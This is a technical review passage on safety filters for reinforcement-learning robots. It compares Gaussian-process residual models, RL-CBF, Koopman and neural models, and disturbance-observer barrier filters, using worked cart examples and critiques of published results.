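A filter also needs to know how far to trust the fit. A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a regression method that returns a mean μ(x), its best guess of the residual, and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and large elsewhere. The designer supplies a *kernel* k(x, x′), which gives how strongly the residuals at two states should resemble each other. For n measurements y, the formulas are

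μ(x) = kᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k

Here K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of measured states, the vector k contains the kernel values between x and each measured state, and σ_n is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The filter then allows for any residual between μ − k_δσ and μ + k_δσ, where the designer chooses k_δ.

Suppose the cart has made one accurate measurement, a push of 0.25 m/s at 2 m from the wall. The kernel gives the push a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s before any data, and its similarity falls off over a length of 0.5 m. With k_δ = 2, the filter allows for these pushes:

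| Distance from wall (m) | μ (m/s) | σ (m/s) | Largest push allowed for (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If the real push is 0.25 m/s everywhere, the cart stops about 35 cm short of the wall. One more measurement there lets it move to about 18 cm from the wall. The cart gains room to move as it gathers data, which it couldn't do with a worst-case limit.

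Fitting a Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of measurements. A robot that records 100 steps a second collects 60,000 measurements in ten minutes, so the designer has to discard or summarise most of them.

### RL-CBF

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) introduced RL-CBF, the best-known use of this idea in reinforcement learning. RL-CBF combines a policy that learns by an ordinary RL algorithm, a barrier filter with a GP residual, and a neural network that reproduces the filter's past corrections. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues are a different group from Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan, whose observer-based filter appeared in earlier sections.

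RL-CBF uses the discrete-time barrier condition, with f̂ and ĝ giving the next state directly. The barrier has to be a straight-line function of the state, h(x) = p·x + q. At each step the filter finds the smallest correction Δu that satisfies

p·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)(u_RL + u_past + Δu) + μ(x)) + q − k_δ|p|·σ(x) ≥ ρh(x) − ξ

The left side is the predicted next value of h minus a margin for the GP's uncertainty. The margin uses |p|, the absolute values of the slopes, so a possible error in any state variable increases the margin, whatever the error's sign. The term u_past is the network's output. The *slack* ξ, which has a penalty weight as large as 10^12, lets the filter violate the condition if the motors are too weak to meet it.

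If the true residual stays within the margin and the slack is zero, h at the next step is at least ρh, so the robot stays in the safe set. If the filter needs slack, the robot stays in the larger set h ≥ −ξ_max/(1 − ρ), provided the slack never exceeds ξ_max anywhere in that set.

The network keeps the policy's search near the actions that the robot executed. Suppose the policy proposes 1.0 m/s towards an obstacle and the filter subtracts 0.5 m/s. An RL algorithm that updates the policy around its own proposal searches near 1.0 m/s, where every action is unsafe. RL-CBF adds the old correction of −0.5 m/s to the next policy's proposal, so the search continues around the executed 0.5 m/s. In principle, this requires the corrections from every earlier round of training. Storing all the old policies and solving their filters in sequence would be impractical, so one network approximates the sum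 of their corrections.

A training run then alternates between driving and fitting:

1. For one episode, the robot executes u_RL + u_past + Δu and records each step.
2. The RL algorithm updates the policy.
3. The network learns to reproduce u_past + Δu from the latest episode.
4. The GP refits the residual to the latest batch of about 1,000 measurements.

An error in the network can slow learning but can't bypass the filter, because the filter checks the sum of the two proposals. With the exact sum of past corrections and one particular RL algorithm, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues can bound how much worse each new policy might be than the last one executed. This bound may not hold when the network approximates the sum of corrections.

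### A pendulum and a line of cars

The first test was a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The safe set contains the angles within one radian of vertical. The simulated pendulum has a mass and a length of 1, but the nominal model uses 1.4 for both. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues trained policies with *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), an on-policy forerunner of PPO, and *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), an off-policy method with a critic. They ran each algorithm with and without RL-CBF.

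Both algorithms, when combined with RL-CBF, kept the pendulum in the safe set throughout training and came close to the best possible reward very quickly. Without RL-CBF, the pendulum went far outside the limits, and the algorithms found a good policy only in some runs. The filter held the pendulum at the edge of the safe set under the first policy but made no corrections by the last one.

The 40% error in both constants is partly on the safe side. The torque needed to hold the pendulum still at a given angle is proportional to mass times length, so the nominal model overestimates it by 96%. At the edge of the safe set, even a filter without a GP would push a resting pendulum back about twice as hard as necessary. The model also underestimates the effect of the motor's torque by a factor of 2.7, which can be dangerous because any outward torque the filter permits moves the pendulum farther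 than predicted. This error depends on the torque, whereas RL-CBF's residual depends only on the state. Each of the four learners used either the whole method or none of it, so the results don't separate the GP's contribution from the filter's.

In the second test, five simulated cars follow each other along a straight road, and the policy controls the fourth. The policy earns more reward for using less fuel and keeping the car 3 m from its neighbours, while the filter enforces a gap of 2 m. The nominal model leaves out drag and describes the neighbouring drivers inaccurately, and the simulator adds random noise to every car's acceleration.

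Cheng, Orosz and colleagues report no violations with RL-CBF under either algorithm. Without it, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training. DDPG failed to find a good policy with or without RL-CBF, but with RL-CBF it stayed safe throughout. This is the paper's most useful result, because a filter that worked only when learning went well would be little help in the early episodes.

The simulated cars were also safer than the theory guarantees. The proof assumes that the dynamics have no randomness. The σ in the formula is the uncertainty about the average residual, so it shrinks as data accumulate, even if each step adds new noise. After 100 measurements in one state with noise of standard deviation 0.1, σ is about 0.01, so a margin of 2σ covers very little of the next step's noise. The cars' safety suggests that the 2 m gap was larger than necessary or that the noise was small.

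### How many standard deviations are enough

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues take k_δ = 2 to give 95% confidence, but that figure applies to one prediction in one state. A margin that fails in 5% of steps would fail about 50 times in a 1,000-step episode, although many of those failures would do no harm because the robot would be far from danger.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how low the failure rate of each check must be for every margin to hold throughout an episode. With two safety limits and 1,000 steps, a 98% chance of this requires a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 per check. If the errors follow a normal distribution, k_δ has to rise from 2 to about 4.4.

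A larger multiplier doesn't help if σ is wrong. The formula for σ uses the locations of the robot's measurements but not the measured residuals. The rest comes from the kernel, which GP software commonly tunes to the data. Suppose the cart takes its first 20 measurements at least 2 m from the wall, and they all lie between 0.01 and 0.03 m/s. The tuned kernel might then give the push a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s everywhere. Near the wall, where the cart has no data, the filter allows for a push of 0.04 m/s. If the floor slopes there and the real push is 0.25 m/s, the cart settles 21 cm past the line, even though the margin nominally covers 95% of cases.

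A fixed k_δ can therefore understate the error most when data are scarce. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan made the opposite criticism, that a GP filter with little data is too strict for the agent to explore. Both can be true because, with little data, the filter's strictness depends on the designer's guess at the kernel, and a kernel that starts with a larger σ gives a stricter filter.

A sound bound has to hold in every state the robot might reach and after every update, all at once. The simplest one limits how fast the residual can change from place to place. If the push can't vary by more than 0.15 m/s per metre, a reading of 0.02 m/s at 2 m from the wall implies at most 0.32 m/s at the wall, which covers the slope. For GPs, a standard bound replaces k_δ with

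κ_n = B + R√(2(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where B limits how large and how rough the true residual can be, as measured by the kernel, R limits the noise, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound ever fails. The term γ_n is the most that n measurements could reveal about the residual, and it grows with n, so the multiplier isn't a constant. The measurements can't supply B, just as they can't supply the limit of 0.15 m/s per metre. Some knowledge of the residual has to come from physics or from the designer.

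An alternative is to measure the model's errors on held-out data and set the margin at a high percentile of them. *Conformal prediction* makes this a guarantee without assuming that the errors are normally distributed, but only if future errors come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Kushwaha and Biron point out that training generally breaks this condition, because the held-out data come from random or hand-designed driving, while the policy keeps changing and visits other states. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would also need about 100,000 held-out transitions, and they used 2,000. They recommend comparing the actual errors with the margin during training, which at least shows when the margin is too small.

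### Curved barriers and a differentiable filter

Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) make three criticisms of RL-CBF in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*. First, its filter is a quadratic program only if h is an affine function of the state, so obstacles must have flat sides. Second, a neural network approximates the past corrections, and a poor approximation can mislead the learner. Third, the RL algorithm treats the filter's corrections as an unexplained part of the environment, which makes learning harder near danger, where the corrections change abruptly.

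Their method keeps the GP, with one for each state variable, but uses the continuous-time barrier condition. There the action appears linearly even if h is curved, so the circular danger area from the first section poses no difficulty. The GPs give a range for each component of the disturbance, and together the ranges form a box. The filter has to satisfy the barrier condition for every disturbance in the box. The worst one is always at a corner, so the condition becomes

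L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + h_x·μ(x) − k_c|h_x|·σ(x) ≥ −βh(x)

This margin is the same as RL-CBF's, except that the slope of h replaces p. The designer again picks the constant multiplier k_c, so the objection about few data applies here too. The continuous-time condition also requires the filter to run often enough. If the policy acts slowly, Emam and colleagues suggest holding its proposed action fixed while the filter solves its program several times, but they leave this to future work.

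The filter replaces the network of past corrections. The critic trains on the executed action, and policy updates are computed by differentiating through the quadratic program, so they can account for how a change in the proposed action would change the filtered action. Markgraf and colleagues found this arrangement especially prone to action aliasing.

The algorithm also uses the residual model to generate training data. It simulates a few steps from recorded states with the nominal model plus the GP and adds the results to the replay buffer, so the policy learns from experience the robot didn't have to gather. The simulated runs have to be short because the model's errors accumulate. They also require a known reward function and full knowledge of the safety constraints, and a robot that detects obstacles only at close range doesn't know all the constraints.

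Emam and colleagues also consider constraints that apply only during training, such as requiring a drone to stay near a safety operator. Their method learns the task separately from these constraints, and they report that the resulting policies perform better when the constraints change.

### Neural residual models

Neural networks handle far more data than a GP, but most give no σ of their own. In *Online Adaptive Compensation for Model Uncertainty*, Munoz Panduro, Kalaria and colleagues (2022) use an *extreme learning machine*, a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights w, so the residual has the form

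d̂(x) = w_1φ_1(x) + … + w_Nφ_N(x)

where each φ is the output of one hidden unit. Fitting w is a linear problem, which a small computer can solve again with each new measurement. Munoz Panduro and colleagues argue that earlier methods handle only errors that don't change with time, because they learn offline or wait until the end of an episode to update. Their own filter updates while the system runs. They tested it on a simulated adaptive cruise control system.

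Updating the fit quickly helps when the disturbance changes slowly. If a push grows by 0.05 m/s every second and the fit averages over the last four seconds, the estimate lags by about 0.1 m/s. A gust that rises within half a second is over before the fit reflects it. A shorter average reacts sooner but is noisier.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the nominal model with several neural networks trained offline on a million recorded transitions. Each network predicts the change in the state as f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u, along with a standard deviation for the noise, and the filter uses the averages across the networks. Because the prediction is linear in the command u, it can account for errors that grow with u. The method also includes a network of past corrections, as in RL-CBF.

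The tests used three simulated legged robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, which earn reward for moving fast but have to obey a speed limit. Over five random seeds, the method had fewer violations than three methods that limit expected cost, all with the limit set to zero, and earned comparable rewards, but it did not eliminate violations. The counts come from test episodes between training updates, so they don't directly measure how safe the robots were while learning. They also leave out the million transitions that came before.

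Narava and colleagues base the safety margin only on the average noise that the networks predict. In theory this is a weakness, because it leaves out a second kind of uncertainty, the disagreement between the networks, which tends to be large where data are scarce. Suppose five networks predict pushes of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m/s, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. A margin of two standard deviations covers 0.1 m/s on either side of the average prediction of 0.2 m/s, which excludes the predictions of 0 and 0.4 m/s.

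The published formula subtracts the margin from the predicted state, which is cautious only if h rises with every state variable. With a speed limit, h falls as speed rises, so subtracting the margin from the predicted speed makes an action look safer. The code may handle this differently. RL-CBF avoids the problem by subtracting its margin from h.

### A Koopman model on six tasks

Kushwaha and Biron also learn the whole model, but a simpler one. They extend the state with 32 extra functions of it and fit a linear rule for how the longer list changes from step to step. The approach takes its name from *Koopman* theory, in which a nonlinear system becomes linear when described by enough functions of its state. Their filter requires

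predicted next h ≥ ρh(x) + m

where m is the 95th percentile of the model's error in h on held-out data. If the error stays below m, the true next value is at least ρh. They used ρ = 0.1 and trained policies with SAC on six simulated tasks, with three random seeds each. The table gives the share of time steps with a violation in tests at the end of training. The last two columns are for SAC with a Lagrangian penalty and with a fixed one.

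| Task | Margin m | SAC alone | Koopman filter | Lagrangian | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 0.0009 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 20.4% | 21.8% |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 0.0009 | 35.0% | 0.0% | 33.2% | 18.3% |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 0.0013 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Walker | 0.698 | 77.8% | 37.0% | 3.3% | 13.1% |
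| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 97.9% | 82.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |

The cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, gives the most striking result, but some of the other figures don't fit it. On the balancing task, the violation rate was 0% with the filter and 23% without it, yet the learner's average cost was 9.6 in both cases. The cart had to stay within 0.2 m of the centre, so h can't exceed 0.4 inside the safe set, but the smallest reported h was about 1.9. The filtered and unfiltered runs may not have used the same limits.

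The quadrotor results are more modest and more plausible. The drone must stay above a minimum altitude, a constraint of relative degree two, so Kushwaha and Biron added vertical speed to h. On the tracking task, the filter cut violations from 12.5% to 0.4%. With a fixed penalty, the violation rate was 0.7% and the reward was higher, at 192.7 compared with 170.6 for the filter.

The filter failed on both legged robots, Walker and HalfCheetah. When a foot strikes the ground, the speed changes too abruptly for the linear model to predict, and adding more functions didn't help much. The margin m is therefore large for these robots. Under the filter's condition, h can hold steady only if it is at least m/(1 − ρ), which is 0.001 for the cart-pole, 0.78 for Walker and 1.98 for HalfCheetah.

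Kushwaha and Biron conclude that the filter was effectively inactive on these robots. They suggest that once h is very negative, the right side of the condition is negative too, so any action satisfies it. The reported values suggest instead that the condition was impossible to meet. At Walker's lowest reported h, −7.81, it requires h to rise to −0.08 in a single step. No motor could do that, so the filter had to fall back on slack. Kushwaha and Biron report frequent use of slack on both robots and say that it voids the guarantee.

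HalfCheetah's reward also fell by 70%. They attribute this to a training term that penalised unsafe proposals even when the filter did little. Still, the margin m is available before training, and here it separated the tasks where the filter could work from the rest.

### Collecting the first data

All these filters need data from the robot before they can keep it safe while it gathers data. RL-CBF runs its first episode before the GP has any measurements, so safety in that episode depends on the nominal model and the designer's choice of σ. Narava and colleagues and Kushwaha and Biron collect data before training the policy. In a simulator, this only takes time. On a physical robot, someone has to collect the data safely, and the filter is meant to prevent behaviour like the random commands that produced the Koopman model's 10,000 transitions. The first data can be collected far from unsafe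 states, but the residual may be different near them.

A safer approach starts with a wide range of possible errors and narrows it. Cohen and Belta (2023), in *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the form of the error is known except for some constants. Their filter initially allows for every possible value of these constants, then narrows the range using data recorded during operation. If the cart's push is the same everywhere and lies between 0 and 0.5 m/s, the filter starts by allowing for 0.5 m/s, and a few seconds of driving in the open can narrow the range for the whole floor. This needs far less data than a GP, but the assumption would be false if the push varied from place to place.

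Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, use a GP to predict the reward of each action instead of learning the dynamics. They tune the heat pump of an electric vehicle, where the action is a temperature setting and the pressure after the compressor must stay below 21 bar. To keep the pressure safe, they use a barrier function that grows as the pressure approaches the limit, and they shrink the steps towards the limit in proportion. The search starts from a setting known to be safe, tries half a degree on either side to find which direction raises the pressure, and stops 1 bar below the limit.

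In simulation, the method respected the limit and came within 1.25% of the best setting, in 28% less experiment time than random exploration and 18% less than exploration guided by uncertainty alone. On a physical test bench, it reached an efficiency within 2% of the optimum. The approach relies on two conditions that a robot moving towards an obstacle does not meet. The heat pump can hold each setting until its output has been steady for two minutes, and Garg and colleagues assume that the pressure only rises or only falls as the setting increases.

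### Wind that changes with time

More data can't fix a residual model whose inputs leave out the cause of the error. Suppose the wind pushes the cart at 0.25 m/s, towards the wall half the time and away from it the other half. At any distance, the measurements average to zero. A GP that depends only on the state treats the variation as measurement noise, so after 100 measurements in one place, μ is close to zero and σ is about 0.025 m/s. With k_δ = 2, the filter allows for a push of 0.05 m/s. If the wind then blows steadily towards the wall, the cart drifts to about 20 cm past the line. More data makes this worse, because σ keeps shrinking while the wind's strength stays the same.

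The wind in Kalaria and colleagues' simulations keeps turning and averages to zero over a full turn, so a learned function of the state alone can't predict it. Adding time as an input works only if the wind repeats on a schedule. An anemometer on the robot would help more, but many robots don't have one.

A disturbance observer estimates the current gust from the motion of the last few steps, without first learning a function. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan compared a filter that uses such an observer with a rerun of the GP approach, and Kalaria and colleagues combined an observer with a learned residual.

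## Estimating the disturbance as it happens

A disturbance observer needs a nominal model but no training data, so it can produce a usable estimate within milliseconds of the start of the first episode. Zhao, Mao and colleagues combined such an observer with a barrier filter in *Adaptive Robust Quadratic Programs using Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2020). Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan later used the combination in reinforcement learning. The estimation rule is older and comes from a type of adaptive control that engineers have used on manned aircraft.

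### A predictor beside the robot

The observer runs a second copy of the nominal model, called the *predictor*, on the robot's computer. The predictor receives the same commands as the motors and produces a predicted state x̂. The prediction error x̃ is the predicted state minus the measured one, x̂ − x. The predicted state changes at the rate

dx̂/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d̂ − ax̃

where d̂ is the current estimate of the disturbance. The constant a is a positive number that the designer picks (it has nothing to do with the a that stood for L_g h earlier). The last term pulls the predicted state towards the measured one.

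Every T seconds, the observer

1. reads the prediction error x̃;
2. sets the estimate to d̂ = −ax̃/(e^(aT) − 1);
3. keeps that estimate until the next reading.

Suppose again that the cart is pushed steadily towards the wall at 0.25 m/s, with a = 1 per second and T = 10 ms. The state x is the distance the cart has travelled, and the command is 1 m/s. The estimate starts at zero, so the predictor advances 10 mm in the first period while the cart advances 12.5 mm, which gives a prediction error of about −2.5 mm. The factor a/(e^(aT) − 1), about 99.5 per second, converts this error into an estimate of 0.2475 m/s, or 99% of the push.

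### Where the gain comes from

Subtracting the robot's true equation of motion from the predictor's removes f(x) + g(x)u, which appears in both. This leaves

dx̃/dt = −ax̃ + d̂ − d

If d is constant during a period, the solution at the end of the period is

x̃_end = e^(−aT)x̃_start + ((1 − e^(−aT))/a)(d̂ − d)

The observer sets d̂ so that its effect exactly cancels what remains of the old error:

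e^(−aT)x̃_start + ((1 − e^(−aT))/a)d̂ = 0

Solving for d̂ gives the formula in step 2. With the old error gone, the new one depends only on the disturbance during the period:

x̃_end = −(1 − e^(−aT))d/a

Putting this into the formula gives the next estimate:

d̂ = ((1 − e^(−aT))/(e^(aT) − 1))d = e^(−aT)d

For a = 1 per second and T = 10 ms, e^(−aT) is 0.990, so the estimate reaches 99% of the disturbance after one period and stays there. The remaining 1% error shrinks with a smaller a or T, but not with time. In the cart example, the predictor stays about 2.5 mm behind the cart for as long as the push lasts.

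### A bound on the estimation error

If the disturbance changes during a period, each component of the estimate equals e^(−aT) times a value that the component had at some moment in that period. The observer then keeps the estimate for another T seconds, so this value can be up to 2T old. To bound the resulting error, Zhao and colleagues assume that the designer knows three constants:

- l_t, the fastest the disturbance can change with time in any one state;
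- l_d, the most it can change per unit of distance between two states;
- b_d, the largest it can be when the state is zero.

These constants limit the size of the disturbance to d_max = l_d·max‖x‖ + b_d, and its rate of change to η = l_t + l_d·v_max. Here v_max is the fastest that the state can change, including the effect of the disturbance. After the first period, the estimation error is at most

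γ(T) = 2√n ηT + √n(1 − e^(−aT))d_max

where n is the number of state variables. The first term covers the age of the estimate and the second covers the missing percentage. The factor √n is there because the components can take their values from different moments. During the first period the estimate is zero, so the error can be as large as d_max.

The bound shrinks to zero as T does, but it can be loose. Cheng and colleagues assume that the disturbance depends only on the state, so they leave out l_t. They call the bound quite conservative and suggest simulating a few plausible disturbances and choosing a smaller margin from the results. This makes the filter less cautious, but the proof no longer guarantees that the margin is large enough.

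Zhao and colleagues tested the observer on a simulated car that has to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The disturbance oscillates ten times a second between −1.96 and 1.96 m/s². They list an error bound of 2.98 m/s² for T = 10 ms and 0.298 m/s² for T = 1 ms. At 10 ms, the bound is larger than the disturbance ever gets, so the observer would be of little use. At 1 ms, however, the constants they list give a bound above 0.8 m/s², not 0.298 m/s². The listed bound still covers the real error, because this disturbance can change by only about 0.25 m/s² in 2 ms.

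With T = 1 ms, the car kept its distance and drove almost as well as one whose filter received the true disturbance. A worst-case filter also kept the car safe, but made it stay farther back and slow down more than necessary. A filter that ignored the disturbance let the car get too close. The simulation updated the filter only every 10 ms, during which the disturbance can change by 1.2 m/s². The bound doesn't cover this change, so the car may have been safe partly because fast swings largely cancel out.

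### The cart with an observer

The filter adds the estimate to the barrier condition and subtracts a margin for the estimation error:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + h_x·d̂ − ‖h_x‖γ(T) ≥ −βh(x)

The true effect of the disturbance, h_x·d, is never lower than h_x·d̂ − ‖h_x‖γ(T). An action that satisfies the barrier condition with this lower bound in place of h_x·d therefore also satisfies the real condition. A barrier filter that uses this bound is called a DOB-CBF.

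For the cart, the speed limit becomes βh − d̂ − γ. Suppose the track is 2 m long and the designer knows that the push is at most 0.3 m/s at the wall, varies by at most 0.1 m/s per metre, and changes by at most 0.5 m/s each second. The cart accepts commands of up to 1 m/s in either direction. Then d_max is 0.5 m/s, η is 0.65 m/s² and, with T = 10 ms, γ is 0.018 m/s. The table shows how far from the wall the cart settles with β = 1 per second. A negative distance means the cart has passed the wall.

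| Steady push | Ordinary filter | Worst-case filter, d_max = 0.5 m/s | Filter with observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s towards the wall | −25 cm | 25 cm | 1.5 cm |
| None | 0 cm | 50 cm | 1.8 cm |
| 0.25 m/s away from the wall | 25 cm | 75 cm | 2.0 cm |

The observer also works in the alternating wind, where the Gaussian process in the previous section failed. A sudden reversal breaks the assumption about l_t, but the estimate is correct again within two periods (20 ms). The cart moves at most 1 cm in that time, and it started 2 cm from the wall, so it doesn't reach the wall.

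### Sensor noise limits how short the period can be

These results assume exact position readings. When aT is small, the factor a/(e^(aT) − 1) is about 1/T, so the observer divides every reading error by T. With T = 10 ms, a single reading that is 1 mm off produces a false disturbance estimate of 0.1 m/s. With T = 1 ms, the same error produces a false estimate of 1 m/s, the cart's top speed. In either case, a false estimate of about the same size appears in the opposite direction in the next period, because the predictor has moved by the false amount.

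If every reading can be up to 1 mm off in either direction, two successive errors can add up. For the cart, the largest possible errors are then as follows:

| Period T | Bound γ(T) without noise (m/s) | Largest error from noise (m/s) | Total (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.002 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 ms | 0.018 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 33 ms | 0.059 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 100 ms | 0.178 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The best period here is about 33 ms. A filter whose margin covers the total would stop the cart about 11 cm from the wall, compared with 1.5 cm when the readings are exact. Errors that fluctuate around zero mostly cancel over many periods, so a smaller margin might work in practice, but it would no longer guarantee safety.

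A constant sensor error, by contrast, doesn't affect the estimate. If the sensor always reads 5 cm too far, the measured and predicted positions shift by the same amount, so x̃ doesn't change. The cart still stops 5 cm farther forward than it should.

For a robot that takes acceleration commands, wind disturbs the speed, so the observer depends on speed readings. With T = 10 ms, an error of 1 cm/s in those readings looks like an acceleration of 1 m/s², which is 40% of the acceleration from wind in Kalaria and colleagues' simulations.

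Kim and Shim (2025), in *Determination of Bandwidth of Q-filter in Disturbance Observers*, analyse this conflict for a related observer that has no barrier filter and cancels the estimated disturbance. Its time constant τ plays the role of T. They prove that, if the noise is below a certain level, the observer meets a given performance target for every τ between a lower and an upper limit. Continuing to reduce τ is sure to help only if there is no noise. The noise term in their equations grows as a power of 1/τ, and the power rises with the relative degree, so the problem is worse for a robot that measures its position but commands its acceleration.

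### An observer in the training loop

Cheng and colleagues trained policies with soft actor-critic, using a DOB-CBF as the safety filter. At each step, the observer updates its estimate of the disturbance, the filter corrects the proposed action, and the replay buffer stores the action that the robot executed. The algorithm does not penalize corrections. For comparison, they trained policies with the Gaussian-process filter from RL-CBF.

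The first robot was a simulated unicycle that had to reach a target without hitting any of three round obstacles. The policy set the robot's forward speed and turning rate, and an unmodelled change in the forward speed simulated slippery ground. The table gives the violation rate during training.

| Training episodes | DOB-CBF | Gaussian-process filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 51–100 | 0.0% | 6.0% |
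| 101–150 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| 151–200 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy trained with the DOB-CBF consistently converged within 60 episodes, while the one trained with the Gaussian process needed at least 90 to perform as well and varied more between the five trials. After 200 episodes, the Gaussian process policy took a more cautious route and stopped just short of the target.

The second robot was a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which had to follow a path while staying inside a circle of radius 0.85 m. The nominal model left out motor friction and air resistance, and each of its two rotors could produce at most 2 newtons of thrust. For this robot, Cheng and colleagues added a third version, in which the policy trained on the nominal model and then continued training with the Gaussian-process filter in place.

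| Training episodes | DOB-CBF | Gaussian-process filter | Gaussian-process filter, pre-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 15.8% | 91.4% | 30.8% |
| 501–1,000 | 2.6% | 79.6% | 22.8% |
| 1,001–1,500 | 0.2% | 59.8% | 20.0% |
| 1,501–2,000 | 0.0% | 40.4% | 7.8% |

If these rates are shares of episodes, the drone left the circle in 93 of its 2,000 episodes with the DOB-CBF and in 1,356 with the Gaussian process. This is a large improvement, but 93 failures would still be far too many for most physical drones.

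The policy trained with the DOB-CBF converged in fewer than 2,000 episodes. In most trials, the policy trained with the Gaussian-process filter was still not as good after 6,000 episodes. The observer's estimates were within 5% of the true disturbance from the beginning, while the Gaussian process still had larger errors after 600,000 steps. Training with the Gaussian process also took at least about three times as much computing time.

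### Why the quadrotor still left the circle

The theorem proves that an action is safe if it passes the filter's test, but not that the motors can always produce such an action. The cart with weak brakes had the same problem. Cheng and colleagues based h on the drone's distance from the centre of the circle, and chose it for a drone with an exact model and unlimited thrust. They acknowledge that this h may not be a valid barrier under thrust limits and disturbances, in which case the guarantee is lost.

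A quadrotor makes the problem worse because its rotors push only along the drone's own axis, so a drone drifting sideways has to tilt before it can brake. The filter's condition uses the second derivative of h, which includes the total thrust but not the commands that tilt the drone. A drone that approaches the boundary quickly at the wrong angle may therefore have no action that keeps it inside.

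A more accurate observer would probably not have helped much, since the estimates were already good in the first episodes. The observer and the filter stayed the same throughout training, so the fall from 15.8% to zero must have come from the policy, which learned to avoid states from which the filter could not save the drone.

The formal definition of a valid DOB-CBF requires the robot to have, in every safe state, an action that can withstand the largest disturbance plus twice the largest estimation error. That error can equal d_max in the first period, so the total can be three times d_max. For the cart this is 1.5 m/s, which is more than its top speed, so the cart fails the definition even though its filter always has a solution. In practice the cart needs only a little more than d_max. An observer can't reduce this requirement further, because the robot must still be able to resist the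 worst disturbance.

The comparison favours the observer in two ways. Sensor noise is the observer's main weakness, and the equations for both simulated robots contain none. The Gaussian-process filter also used the constant multiplier k_δ, which Cheng and colleagues themselves consider incorrect, and a larger margin might have prevented some of its violations. But the disturbances were mostly repeatable ones that a Gaussian process can learn, so the experiments don't test how well the observer follows changing wind. Cheng and colleagues leave tests on a physical robot to future work.

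### Estimating only the effect on the barrier

The filter doesn't need the entire disturbance, only its effect on h, which is the single number s = h_x·d. Daş and Murray (2022), in *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, estimate this number directly. Their observer calculates

ŝ = kh − ε, with dε/dt = k(L_f h + L_g h u + ŝ)

where ε is an auxiliary variable and k is the observer's gain, in units of "per second". Substituting dh/dt = L_f h + L_g h u + s gives

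dŝ/dt = k(s − ŝ)

The estimate therefore moves towards the true value at a rate proportional to the remaining error. The designer tunes only k, however many state variables the robot has. If s changes by at most b_h per second, the error eventually falls to b_h/k or less. For the cart, with b_h = 0.65 m/s² and k = 100 per second, this bound is 0.0065 m/s. Daş and Murray warn that a high gain amplifies noise. With k = 100 per second, a sudden 1 mm reading error changes the estimate by 0.1 m/s, just as it did with T = 10 ms.

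They tested the method on simulated cruise control and on a simulated Segway climbing a 20-degree slope missing from its model. In both tests, the system left the safe set with an ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the observer. The cruise-control disturbance oscillates ten times a second, and the observer gain k is 100 per second. By the observer's equation, the estimation error has about half the amplitude of the disturbance, so this gain is rather low for such a fast disturbance.

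Daş and Murray subtract the full error bound at every moment, including the large error at the start. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, use the same observer but prove a tighter bound and replace the changing margin with a constant one, σ. They also no longer require s to have a derivative, only a limit on how fast it can change. Their theorem offers two ways to guarantee safety:

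- σ covers both the initial error e_0 and the later error b_h/k, and the robot can start anywhere in the safe set;
- σ covers only b_h/k, the gain k is larger than β, and h is at least (|e_0| − b_h/k)/(k − β) at the start.

The second option gives the estimate time to improve before the robot can reach the boundary. In a simulation, an automated truck follows another vehicle over hills that its model leaves out. The initial error is 10 m/s, the later error is at most 1 m/s and β is 0.25 per second. A margin that always covers the initial error would keep the truck about 40 m farther back than necessary, while a margin of 1 m/s adds about 4 m. For the cart with k = 100 per second and an initial error of 0.25 m/s, the second option only requires the cart to start at least 2.5 mm from the wall.

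The truck can't use such a high gain because its engine and brakes respond late, and Alan and colleagues show that a high gain combined with this delay makes the truck's motion unstable. If the delay is longer than about 3.1 s, no choice of β and k is stable. For a delay of 0.8 s, they chose k = 0.55 per second, which required a margin of 1.96 m/s, or about 8 m of extra distance. The truck stayed safe in a simulation with recorded road slopes and traffic speeds, even when the vehicle ahead braked hard on a steep descent. This result comes from one simulated drive and isn't a guarantee, because the safety theorem doesn't cover the delay.

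### Disturbances that act before the motors do

All the observers so far work best when the disturbance and the action first appear in the same derivative of h. An unmatched disturbance appears in an earlier derivative than the action, as the speed of a conveyor belt does when the cart on it takes acceleration commands. The second derivative of h then contains the rate at which the belt's speed is changing, which is also unknown.

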